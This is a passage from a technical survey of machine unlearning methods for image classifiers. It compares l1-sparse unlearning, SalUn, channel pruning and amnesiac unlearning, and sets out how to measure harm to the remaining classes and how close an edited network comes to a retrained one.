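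With the ℓ1 penalty, the network recognised 0% of the removed training images. Its test accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, against 94.8% for the retrained model, and the run took 2.5 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. The method also worked on ImageNet, a far larger dataset than most unlearning papers use. There the network recognised 0.15% of the removed images, and its test accuracy was 68.0%, against 69.5% after retraining. The run took 2.9 hours instead of 26.2.

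Removing classes is also useful for reasons other than privacy, because some ImageNet classes make a network a slightly worse starting point for other tasks. Removing 300 of these classes with ℓ1-sparse unlearning raised accuracy on Oxford Pets from 85.7% to 86.3%. Retraining without them gave the same gain but took about twice as long.

The penalty strength needs tuning. Jia and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.1 and settled on about 0.0005. They recommend starting at twice the chosen value and lowering it steadily to zero, so that the last passes can restore accuracy. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, this schedule gave 91.3% test accuracy, compared with 87.3% with a constant penalty and 94.4% after retraining.

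Pruning first raises another problem, because the forget set may influence which weights survive. Jia and colleagues therefore prune only once, removing the smallest weights. A method that alternates training and pruning gave more accurate networks but did not make unlearning easier, which they attribute to its heavy reliance on the full training data. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) treats the pattern of surviving weights as something to unlearn too. If a network was pruned before the request to forget arrived, unlearning then means finding a new pattern as well as new weights.

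ℓ1-sparse unlearning failed most clearly on faces. After Wu and Harandi used it to remove 10% of the identities from a face recogniser, the network still recognised 98.8% of those people's training images, barely fewer than after plain fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the features that identify one face also help identify others, so training on the retain set preserves almost every weight that the removed faces use. A stronger penalty might have worked better but reduced accuracy more on the other identities.

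### SalUn: training selected weights on wrong labels

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced saliency unlearning in *SalUn*. The steps for a classifier are:

1. Compute the average gradient of the loss on the forget set, and take the absolute value for each weight.
2. Select every weight whose value is at or above the median, and freeze the other half of the network.
3. Give each forget image a random wrong label $y'$.
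4. Train the selected weights to minimise the loss on these wrong labels plus β times the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\ell(x,y') + \beta\,L_{\text{retain}} .$$

The paper calls this constant α. The score resembles the connection sensitivity in Scissorhands but isn't multiplied by the weight, so a tiny weight with a very steep slope can rank near the top.

Fan and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 with ten passes of this training. The network then recognised 0.1% of that class's training images and 99.9% of the others. Its test accuracy was 94.6%, about two points above the retrained model's. The run took 2.5 minutes, while retraining took 42. Random labelling without a mask left accuracy on the removed class at 10.7%, so restricting the training to half the weights seems to help.

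It is less certain whether it matters which half of the weights is chosen. Habbati and colleagues found that a random half removed the class just as well. When Fan and colleagues tried random masks in an image generator, some of the pictures came out as noise or lost quality. These examples come from one generator, so they don't settle the question for classifiers.

The setting most specific to SalUn is the share of weights to train, which must be large enough to remove the class but small enough to avoid damaging the rest of what the model learned. When Fan and colleagues tried to remove "airplane" from the image generator, training 10% of the weights failed, while training 90% worked but lowered image quality. In random removal from CIFAR-10, the best share shrank as the forget set grew. Adaptive SSD does the opposite and changes more weights for a larger forget set. The two rules suit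 different kinds of edits, so neither is a good basis for choosing the share in the other method.

#### Can the network memorise the wrong labels?

Wu and Harandi object that SalUn could memorise information about the forget set while attaching wrong labels to it. Networks can fit random labels perfectly, but only by learning something about each individual image. If one picture of a truck is labelled "frog" and another "ship", the features that trucks share can't predict which label each picture has.

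How far this applies depends on how often the code draws the labels. The network can memorise labels that are drawn once, but if the code draws new ones on every pass, the best the network can do is spread its probability evenly over the nine wrong classes. Its average loss on the wrong labels then cannot stay below $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. On CIFAR-100 the limit is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If the owner used fixed labels, a loss on them well below this limit means that the network has memorised which wrong label belongs to which image.

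Drawing new labels can make the network spread its answers evenly across classes on the removed images, which could make those images easier for an attacker to pick out. Such answers are unusual, because a retrained network would probably classify many trucks quite confidently as cars. Golatkar and colleagues found that after random labelling, the network's uncertainty on the removed images clustered at the level of pure guessing.

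Wu and Harandi's results only partly support their objection. After SalUn removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the network still classified 88.6% of the removed images correctly, against 75.1% for the retrained model. Because these answers were correct, the result shows incomplete forgetting rather than memorised wrong answers. When they removed face identities, SalUn matched the retrained model on forget accuracy (0%) and membership inference, but its test accuracy was lower, at 78.4% against 87.0%.

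Golatkar and colleagues give some further support. Their network quickly relearned the removed data after random labelling, which suggests that much of the information was still in the weights. But it also relearned the data quickly after gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning, so wrong labels are not the only possible cause.

### Removing whole channels

A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional network. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed class-discriminative channel pruning, which removes the channels most specific to the unwanted class. Jia and colleagues cite it as evidence that removing channels helps with unlearning in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

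A small experiment by Golatkar and colleagues shows why it might make sense to prune whole channels. They trained two networks on handwritten digits from the same random seed, one with images of the digit 5 and one without. Some filters were identical in both networks, while others had become specific to the digit 5 and differed. If a class has filters of its own, removing them also makes the network smaller and faster, whereas setting scattered weights to zero leaves the network's shape unchanged.

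The disadvantage of pruning whole channels is that it can discard weights that also serve other classes. In the last layers of a ResNet-18, one filter has 4,608 weights, and removing its channel discards all of them. SSD can shrink a few weights in a filter and leave the rest unchanged.

### Subtracting stored training updates

In amnesiac unlearning, the model's owner saves the change that each training batch made to the weights, along with a list of the images in the batch. To remove some images later, the owner subtracts the change made by each batch that contained them. This also removes what the network learned from the other images in those batches.

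Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) prune the stored changes to limit this damage in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*. If $\Delta w_b$ is the change from batch $b$, the edited network is

$$w' = w - \sum_{b\,\in\,\text{affected}} P\odot\Delta w_b ,$$

where $P$ contains ones for the changes to subtract and zeros for the rest. They prune about 90% of the changes in the early layers, which hold general features, and 40% to 50% in the last ones. No fine-tuning follows.

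Gogineni and Nadimi removed class 3 (cats) from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 0% on cats and 73.7% on the other classes, almost the same as the retrained model's 73.6%. Subtracting the full changes left only 13.6% accuracy on the other classes. These networks are weak because they were trained for only eight passes over the data, and ResNet-18s in other papers reach about 94% on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether the method would work as well after the much longer training needed to reach that accuracy.

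Pruning at random worked better than keeping the largest changes. Gogineni and Nadimi explain that the largest changes carry important features of the other classes, so subtracting them does more harm. SalUn's mask also relies on a plausible measure of importance, and it did no better than random selection.

The method depends on how the owner arranged the batches. With ordinary shuffling, a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about a one in 700,000 chance of containing no cats. Nearly every batch would then count as affected, and subtracting all their changes would return the network to its random starting weights. Subtracting a random part of the changes should not affect cats more than dogs. Gogineni and Nadimi show results with 2% to 10% of batches affected. An owner can keep the share that low for a whole class only by grouping its images into a few batches before training starts.

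Storage is another obstacle. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 produce 3,128 sets of weight changes. For a ResNet-18, which is 44 megabytes, these take up about 140 gigabytes. Pruning saves 75% on average, which still leaves about 35 gigabytes.

Gogineni and Nadimi also propose two methods that work on an already trained network because they need no stored changes. One trains on wrong labels and the other uses gradient ascent on the forget set. Both update only some of the weights in each layer and select different weights after every pass.

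They recommend updating different layers for the two methods. For wrong labels, they update most of the early layers and little of the later ones, arguing that general features withstand wrong labels. For gradient ascent, they do the reverse, arguing that general features are easy to corrupt. Both explanations might be right, but a model's owner should test each arrangement rather than rely on them.

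### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on which data the owner still has. If the owner has deleted the forget images, they cannot use SSD, Scissorhands or SalUn, but ℓ1-sparse unlearning still works because it trains only on the retain set. If the owner has deleted the retain set instead, Fisher Forgetting, like SSD, can use stored scores, from which it subtracts the forget set's contribution.

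When both sets are available, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse unlearning are reasonable alternatives to Scissorhands for ordinary image classes, and each took about 6% of the retraining time on CIFAR-10. For faces, the evidence favours SalUn or Scissorhands. Partial amnesiac unlearning suits only an owner who, before training begins, already expects removal requests.

The table leaves out channel pruning and methods such as Hatami and colleagues' own, which removes directions specific to the unwanted class instead of editing individual weights.

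| Method | What it edits | Data required | Fine-tuning | Settings to tune | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | A small share of weights, shrunk | Forget set and stored scores | None | α, λ | A poor α damages other classes or leaves the class in place |
| Scissorhands | Up to 10% of weights, reset | Forget and retain sets | Whole network | $k$, γ, learning rate, passes | Loses knowledge that the retain set cannot restore |
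| Fisher Forgetting | All weights, with added noise | Retain set, or forget set and stored scores | None | Noise strength | Accuracy on other classes fell to chance on CIFAR-100 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | Smallest weights, set to zero | Retain set | Remaining weights | Share pruned, learning rate, passes | Still recognised 26.4% of the removed class's training images on CIFAR-10 |
| ℓ1-sparse unlearning | All weights, pushed towards zero | Retain set | Part of the method | Penalty strength and schedule, learning rate, passes | Still recognised 98.8% of removed people's training images |
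| SalUn | Half the weights, retrained | Forget and retain sets | Part of the method | Share of weights, β, learning rate, passes | Lowered test accuracy on faces; may memorise wrong labels |
| Partial amnesiac unlearning | Stored changes, partly subtracted | Records of every training batch | None | Share pruned in each layer | Cannot be applied without records from the original training |

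## What the remaining classes lose

In its developers' tests, SSD usually lowered accuracy on the remaining classes only slightly, and the failed "baby" edit was the one severe exception. When Foster and colleagues removed rockets from CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 lost 1.7 percentage points on the other 99 classes and still scored higher than the retrained model. A Vision Transformer stayed at 88.9%, about a point below its retrained counterpart. Removing mushrooms, lamps or the sea lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 points, and removing one person from a face recogniser lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

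Scissorhands has a more mixed record. After Wu and Harandi removed 10% of the identities from a face recogniser, its test accuracy on the other people was 80.2%, against 87.0% for the retrained model. Removing half the identities left a similar gap, 81.6% against 88.1%. When they removed one digit from an SVHN classifier, Scissorhands scored 95.2% and the retrained model 92.4%. This is probably because the retrained model was weak. It got 97.8% of its own training images right, against 99.8% for the Scissorhands network, which had ten extra passes of training.

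The face results also show why retain accuracy should be measured on test images. For the people it kept, the edited recogniser's accuracy was only 2.8 points below the retrained model's on training images, but 6.8 points below on test images.

### A fairer baseline than the original network

After SSD removed each of five CIFAR-20 classes from the ResNet-18, accuracy on the other classes rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Some gain is expected because the original network mistakes a few retained images for the removed class, and once it can no longer predict that class, it labels some of them correctly.

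An owner can measure this gain by blocking the removed class's score without changing the weights. Blocking never turns a right answer on a retained image into a wrong one, so accuracy on the remaining classes can only rise or stay the same. In Hatami and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it rose from 84.8% to 86.8% with one class blocked and from 84.6% to 89.4% with two. An edit that removed one class and left accuracy at 84.8% would match the original network but be two points worse than blocking. With 100 classes, the gain was only 0.1 points, so the original network is a good enough baseline there.

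### The 2026 re-test

Hatami and colleagues compared their own removal method with SSD, SalUn and several others. They trained a small five-layer convolutional network (CNN-5), a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed a single class in some experiments and several at once in others. Every method started from the same trained network, and all the accuracies come from test images.

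SSD brought accuracy on the removed classes to 0% in every case, but on the ResNet-18 it did great damage to the rest. The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes after the removal of one class from that network:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 84.8% | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Retrained model | 99.4% | 86.0% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
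| Blocking the class's score | 99.5% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 53.5% |
| Training on random wrong labels | 99.5% | 86.3% | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| SalUn | 99.2% | 64.0% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| SSD | 99.1% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 25.5% |
| Hatami and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 86.2% | 59.3% | 52.8% |

The other two architectures mostly escaped. This table shows accuracy on the remaining classes before and after SSD:

| Network | Removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
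|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | One class | 89.6% → 94.1% | 67.5% → 66.2% | 54.9% → 54.8% |
| CNN-5 | Several | 89.7% → 89.7% | 67.6% → 44.7% | 54.8% → 54.9% |
| ResNet-18 | One class | 84.8% → 65.1% | 59.7% → 31.9% | 53.4% → 25.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Several | 84.6% → 66.3% | 59.6% → 30.5% | 53.3% → 25.6% |
| Vision Transformer | One class | 73.9% → 75.4% | 48.1% → 45.9% | 37.6% → 37.7% |
| Vision Transformer | Several | 74.4% → 76.4% | 48.0% → 48.0% | 37.5% → 37.7% |

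SSD did little harm to the Vision Transformer in both the original paper and the re-test, although the re-tested networks were far less accurate to begin with. The results differ for the ResNet-18, which lost two points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Foster and colleagues' tests and 28 in Hatami and colleagues' tests.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The settings don't easily explain the gap. Hatami and colleagues used α = 25 instead of 10, which should do less harm on the same scores. In the re-test, they also used a slightly different rule to shrink the selected weights, dividing each by one plus λ times its importance ratio. With λ = 1 and a ratio of 26, this leaves 1/27 of the weight instead of 1/26, a negligible difference.

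The Fisher scores are a more likely cause. With exact scores, α = 25 would select nothing for a CIFAR-10 class, yet SSD removed the class completely and lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on the others by about 20 points. Either the code averaged gradients over batches before squaring them, which inflates the ratios, or the threshold was lower than 25. Both are possible, because the supplement doesn't specify how the code computed the scores and mentions that the researchers adjusted settings for certain datasets and architectures. Batch averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, since the original SSD code has the same error.

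The starting networks also differed in accuracy. Hatami and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 59.7% on CIFAR-100, about 17 points below Foster and colleagues', and correctly classified only 38% of the test images of the class they later removed. Fisher scores tend to be high for a poorly learned class, so more weights may have crossed the threshold.

That 38% seems to come from a single class, although the paper describes the one-class results as averages over five. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so an average over five classes usually wouldn't be a whole number, yet every one-class forget accuracy in the CIFAR-100 results is. If the figure does come from a single class, the fall to 31.9% is one unlucky or badly tuned case. The results for removing several classes at once have a similar problem. The paper describes removing 5% of the classes, which would be five on CIFAR-100 and ten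 on Tiny ImageNet, but the decimals in the published results fit three classes on both.

Two patterns in the tables suggest that something was wrong with the ResNet-18 runs themselves. First, SSD did almost the same damage whether it removed one class or several. Second, SalUn scored 22 to 28 points lower than training on random wrong labels on the three harder datasets, and its scores nearly matched SSD's. SalUn is the same procedure as random-label training except that it updates only half the weights, and on the other two architectures those two methods scored within about a point of each other. It's hard to see how freezing half the weights could cause such a drop, or why methods as different as SalUn and SSD should fail by nearly the same amount.

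Some of the SSD results for the CNN-5 are also odd. SSD's 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than three points higher than that of either the retrained model or the network with the removed class's score blocked. When SSD removes two classes, its accuracy on the others exactly equals the original network's on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Large disagreements like this are common in the field. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, used Fisher Forgetting to remove ten CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-18 and kept 74.6% accuracy on the remaining classes. Foster and colleagues removed only one class with the same method and kept 1.2%. In Ha and colleagues' tests, SalUn kept only 17.3%, apparently because they ran it without its retain-set term.

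The re-test is therefore good evidence that a careless or unlucky SSD run can halve a ResNet's accuracy while forget accuracy looks perfect, but it is weak evidence about SSD with exact scores and a tuned threshold. Doubling α recovered 29 points in the "baby" case, and the re-test does not rule out a similar recovery.

### What an average hides

Average retain accuracy can look healthy while a few classes are badly damaged. Suppose that removing rockets costs tractors and the three other classes under the same CIFAR-20 label 25 points each, and costs the other 95 nothing. The average over 99 classes then falls by

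$$\frac{4\times 25}{99}\approx 1.0 \text{ point}.$$

SSD's average loss in the rocket case could come from a drop of 1.7 points in every remaining class, or from a drop of 43 points in each of four classes, such as tractor, and none in the others. Foster and colleagues report only the average, so their results don't show whether the edit was mild or badly damaged the network's accuracy on a few classes.

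The same arithmetic shows that the "baby" failure extended beyond the most similar classes, which are boy, girl, man and woman. If the network had recognised 76% of each before the edit and none afterwards, the average would have fallen by about 3 points. It fell by 32, so at least 29 points of the loss came from classes unrelated to people. Such widespread damage suggests that the threshold was the cause.

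### Harm to similar classes and images

The aquarium-fish test in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* gives some direct evidence that SSD harms a removed class's neighbours, but the most detailed measurements are of other methods. Ha and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and averaged the features of that class's images to form a prototype. They ranked the test images of the other nine classes by how close their features in the original network were to the prototype, and measured accuracy on the nearest 2% (180 images) and the nearest 10% (900 images).

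| Method | All remaining classes | Nearest 10% | Nearest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0% | 77.6% | 57.8% |
| Retrained model | 94.7% | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| DELETE | 94.0% | 78.8% | 74.4% |
| SalUn | 89.1% | 73.2% | 63.9% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 87.0% | 65.1% | 56.1% |

(DELETE uses distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs.)

The original network does badly on the nearest images because it often misclassifies them as the class to be removed. Retraining without that class raises accuracy on the nearest 2% by 23 points. SalUn raises it by six points, so it appears to help these images when compared with the original network, but it leaves them 17 points below the retrained model. Ha and colleagues say that accuracy drops more on the nearest images, but for the nearest 2% this is true of most methods only when they are compared with the retrained model.

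The harm is more concentrated when there is less of it. DELETE classified about 60 fewer images correctly than the retrained model, and the nearest tenth of the images accounts for nearly 80% of that shortfall. SalUn classified about 500 fewer correctly, with less than a fifth of the shortfall in the nearest tenth. A method with an almost perfect average may therefore do most of its damage to the nearest images, but checking only those images would miss most of the loss when the average is poor.

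*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) also uses retraining as the reference, and finds that several unlearning methods differ from it systematically on examples close to the forget set. The choice of reference matters because retraining changes some answers too. A network that has never seen a rocket may classify a few unusual pictures of towers differently, and such changes shouldn't be attributed to the unlearning method. The paper therefore counts only the harm to examples that retraining would have preserved.

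The most likely source of local harm in Scissorhands is its ranking of weights, which uses only the forget set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy in a closely related method that resets 30% of the weights and then fine-tunes them. The remedy scores weights as Scissorhands does, but separately on the forget and retain sets, and ranks them by the difference or ratio of the two scores. The ratio version combines Scissorhands' score with SSD's comparison.

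The experiments measured the harm by matching each forgotten image to the retained image of the same class with the most similar features. This gave 4,575 distinct neighbours for 5,000 forgotten images. Across eleven settings, taking the retain set into account consistently reduced the damage to those neighbours. The forgotten images were chosen at random from CIFAR-10, so the results are only indirect evidence for removing whole classes. When a whole class is removed, no retained image shares its label, so the model's owner would have to look for neighbours in other classes.

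Removing a class does not always harm related classes. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) removed classes such as "basketball", "revolver" and "school bus" from CLIP by editing one layer. Accuracy on related classes stayed about as high as on ImageNet as a whole. The paper chose the related classes in two ways, by meaning and by which classes the model scored highest. The second method is safer because a network can confuse classes that people would not group together.

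#### A measure that needs no retained images

An owner who has discarded the training data can use a measure that Ha and colleagues propose, which needs only images of the removed class. It adds tiny changes to each image, chosen to push the original network towards a different answer, so that the altered images lie close to the boundary with the other classes. The original network's probabilities on those images, with the removed class $f$ taken out, are

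$$\tilde p_c = \frac{p_c}{1-p_f}\quad\text{for every other class } c .$$

The measure is the average distance between the original network's probabilities and the edited network's. A low value means the edit preserved how the original network divided probability among the neighbouring classes.

On this measure, the retrained model scores 0.24, worse than SalUn (0.17) or DELETE (0.12). The measure therefore reflects closeness to the original network rather than to a retrained one. This suits an owner who wants to remove an ability and keep everything else unchanged, but it is the wrong test for a deletion request, where the aim is to match a network that was never trained on the data.

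### Repeated removals

Foster and colleagues expect repeated SSD edits to degrade the network eventually, and sooner if α and λ are badly chosen. Hatami and colleagues tested this by removing nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a CNN-5, one after another:

| Round | Class removed | Remaining classes, retrained | Remaining classes, SSD | Newly removed class, SSD | All removed classes so far, SSD |
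|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airplane | 89.2% | 86.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Automobile | 88.7% | 70.8% | 42.3% | 21.2% |
| 3 | Bird | 90.1% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| 4 | Cat | 94.2% | 77.4% | 37.8% | 20.0% |
| 5 | Deer | 95.0% | 81.0% | 58.3% | 27.9% |
| 6 | Dog | 97.0% | 77.8% | 94.1% | 38.9% |
| 7 | Frog | 97.1% | 70.9% | 98.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | Horse | 97.5% | 63.7% | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| 9 | Ship | 100% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 54.3% |

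The task gets easier as classes disappear, so the retrained model reaches 100% when only trucks are left. SSD's fall from 86.4% to 56.0% therefore understates the decline. Its gap to the retrained model grew from 3 points in the first round to 18 in the second and 44 in the last.

The figures in the last column rise because SSD increasingly failed to remove new classes, while the classes removed earlier stayed roughly where they were. After the seventh round, the seven removed classes averaged 47.4%, and frogs, the newest, were at 98.2%. The other six must therefore have averaged 38.9%, the same as a round earlier.

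One possible cause is that the code recomputed the reference score, $F_{\text{all}}$, after each edit using the full training set, which still contained the classes already removed. The edited network gives images from those classes very low probabilities for their old labels, so these images would dominate $F_{\text{all}}$, lower the ratios for the next class and leave few weights above the threshold. An owner who recomputes the scores between requests should leave out every class already removed.

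SalUn failed differently. It removed each new class completely, but in the second round average accuracy on the two removed classes was 45.7%, so the network recognised about 91% of airplanes again. Plain training on random wrong labels gave almost the same result. This would happen if the later rounds treated airplanes as retained data, which is an easy mistake to make. Hatami and colleagues' own method stayed close to the retrained model in all nine rounds.

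*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that problems with repeated requests are widespread. It tested five methods on a sequence of removals, including whole classes from Tiny ImageNet. Most methods reduced accuracy on a single removed class to nearly 0%, but removals became less complete as requests accumulated, and some methods also partly reversed earlier removals.

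Removing nine classes out of ten is an extreme test. Removing a few people from a face recogniser trained on hundreds should harm the remaining classes much less, because each request involves a far smaller share of the data. Still, the largest jump in SSD's gap came at the second request, so even the first few requests may not be safe.

### What to measure before accepting an edit

1. Before editing, list the classes most at risk. Block the removed class's score in the original network and note which classes its images go to instead. Add any that are close in meaning.
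2. Measure accuracy on every remaining class separately, using test images that played no part in choosing the settings. Compare each with the original network with the removed class's score blocked, and with a retrained model if there is one.
3. For each class, count the images that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. If 15 got worse and 5 got better, the net loss is 10 images, with a margin of chance of about $\sqrt{15+5}\approx 4.5$. Among 99 classes, one or so could show a loss like that by luck. Pooling the classes listed in step 1 gives a steadier figure.
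4. Rank the remaining test images by how close their features are to the removed class's prototype, and measure accuracy on the nearest 2% and 10%.
5. After a second or later request, measure every class removed so far as well as the newest.
6. Compare the results with limits fixed in advance, one for the average and a separate one for the worst class. A loss of one point on average might be acceptable when a loss of 25 points on tractors is not.

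If accuracy drops only in the neighbouring classes, the owner can first try a higher α in SSD or a smaller reset in Scissorhands. If it drops across unrelated classes, the owner should check the scoring code before tuning anything. These checks apply to one edited network, and another trained the same way may respond differently to the same edit.

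## Comparing the result with a retrained model

Training is random, so there is no single retrained model to compare an edited network with. The same code and data produce a different network each time, depending on the starting weights and the order of the images. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore define deletion by comparing probability distributions. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. Written for a whole forget set (theirs covers one example at a time), their condition is

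$$U(A(D), S, D) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D\setminus S),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. If one person trained and edited a thousand networks, and another trained a thousand without the forget set, the two collections would differ only by chance.

Approximate methods need a looser condition. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use one with two tolerances, ε and δ. For every set $R$ of possible networks,

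$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. For example, $R$ could be all the networks that label most rockets "skyscraper". If 30% of retrained networks do this, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 27% and 33% of edited networks must do it too. Setting both tolerances to zero gives the exact condition again.

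An attacker who tries to tell edited networks from retrained ones can estimate ε. If $a$ is the share of edited networks the attacker mistakes for retrained ones, and $b$ the share of the opposite mistakes, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}.$$

If δ = 0 and an attacker's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the attacker does no better than a coin toss, the lower bound on ε is only zero. A failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a better attacker might still succeed.

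Neither SSD nor Scissorhands has a proven upper bound on ε. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD has no mathematical guarantee of unlearning. The proofs in Wu and Harandi's paper derive the sensitivity score and the projected step, but don't bound how far the final network is from a retrained one. The evidence for both methods therefore comes entirely from measurements.

### Why matching scores is not enough

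Very different networks can have the same forget accuracy. A network that labels every rocket "mushroom" scores 0%, and so does one that divides rockets between "skyscraper" and "bottle". Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different forgetting scores on a test based on ε.

Reordering a network's neurons changes the position of its weights but not its outputs, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with weights that are far apart, so comparing weights directly doesn't reliably show whether an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one.

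A cheap improvement on forget accuracy is to record which classes the removed images go to. If $p_c$ is the share that the retrained model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the edited network's share, the difference is

$$\tfrac12\sum_c |p_c-q_c|.$$

Suppose the retrained model labels 40% of rockets "skyscraper", 30% "bottle" and 30% something else, and the edited network's shares are 70%, 10% and 20%. The difference is then 30%, even though both networks have a forget accuracy of zero. Two retrained models will also differ somewhat, so a second retrained model is needed to judge whether 30% is large.

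### When a lower score is worse

The "sea" subclass of CIFAR-20 shows why forgetting scores should not always be as low as possible, since a retrained network still recognises most sea images. Foster and colleagues' results for the ResNet-18 were:

| Network | Accuracy on sea images | Share classified as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Retrained | 91.5% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.7% | 62.8% |
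| SSD | 75.4% | 21.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Training on random wrong labels | 46.8% | 4.5% |

(Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set.)

Training on wrong labels gives the lowest accuracy but is furthest from the retrained model. SSD and Bad Teacher have almost the same accuracy but very different membership scores, so neither column is enough alone. Fine-tuning is closest to the retrained model if both columns count equally, but it reduces accuracy on the retained data by ten percentage points.

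Unusual mistakes can reveal what the owner removed. Foster and colleagues report that Chundawat and colleagues (2023), who proposed Bad Teacher, call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing a mushroom. Nobody would expect that mistake from a network that had never seen a Boeing.

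The effect is easy to measure in random removal. After Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images by training on wrong labels, the network correctly classified 59.0% of them, compared with 90.2% of the retained data. Someone with a list of candidate images could guess that the owner had removed every image the network misclassified, which would catch 41% of the removed images and wrongly flag only about 10% of the others. The same guess would fail with the retrained model, which correctly classified 94.1% of the removed images.

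When the owner removes a whole class, forget accuracy should be zero, but the right membership score may be higher. For the CIFAR-20 class "vehicles 2", the membership inference attack classified 13.5% of the forget set as training data for the retrained ResNet-18, compared with 6.7% after SSD and 0.0% after Bad Teacher.

Comparing the result with a retrained model assumes that the owner wants a network that was never trained on the data. An owner may instead want to remove an ability. If the network must not recognise the sea, the retrained model is a poor target because it still recognises 91.5% of the sea images, and a lower score is better.

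### Reading membership scores

Papers report membership inference on different scales, and two of them run in opposite directions:

| Source | What the number means | Value to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Share of the forget set classified as training data | The retrained model's, 0.2% to 13.5% for whole CIFAR classes on a ResNet-18 |
| Wu and Harandi | Probability that a forget-set image was not training data | The retrained model's, 100% for whole classes |
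| Hayes and colleagues | Attack accuracy on an equal mix of removed and unseen images | 50% |

Subtracting a score in the SSD paper from 100% puts it on the Scissorhands scale, so SSD's 2.2% on rockets becomes 97.8%. Both papers' scores then run in the same direction, but they are comparable only if the attacks also use the same outputs and training images.

Wu and Harandi mark higher scores as better in their tables, which is misleading for random removal because the target is the retrained model's score. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 50.2% and SalUn scored 74.7%, so SalUn missed the target by 24.5 points.

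A failed removal can still get a good membership score, as SSD's "lamp" edit did. Wu and Harandi tried to remove one digit from an SVHN classifier by fine-tuning. The network still recognised 82.8% of that digit's training images, but its membership score was 93.7%. When they used SalUn to remove half the identities from a face recogniser, the network still recognised 54.9% of the removed people's training images, but its membership score was 99.95%. An owner should therefore check forget accuracy first.

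### The average gap

Wu and Harandi summarise each result as an average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model over four measures. For Scissorhands on the SVHN digit, the calculation is:

| Measure | Scissorhands | Retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy (training images) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Test accuracy | 95.18% | 92.36% | 2.82 |
| Retain accuracy (training images) | 99.84% | 97.81% | 2.03 |
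| Membership score | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average gap | | | 1.21 |

When a method successfully removes a whole class, the forget accuracy and membership terms of the average gap are both zero. The average still includes them, so it is half the mean of the other two terms. For faces, Scissorhands' average gap was only 2.82, although its test accuracy was 6.8 points below the retrained model's.

The average gap also ignores the direction of each difference. Scissorhands did better than the retrained model on both of the non-zero measures, and its score got worse as a result. A network with 89.54% test accuracy and 95.78% retain accuracy would have the same average gap of 1.21, despite being 5.6 points worse on new images. In the SVHN test, the methods that removed the digit completely rank in opposite orders on the two measures:

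| Method | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 95.8% | 1.41 |
| Scissorhands | 95.2% | 1.21 |
| ℓ1-sparse unlearning | 93.8% | 0.77 |

It would be strange to prefer a network for matching the accuracy of this retrained model, which was probably undertrained and whose test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The argument for penalising extra accuracy is that any difference counts against a network meant to be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

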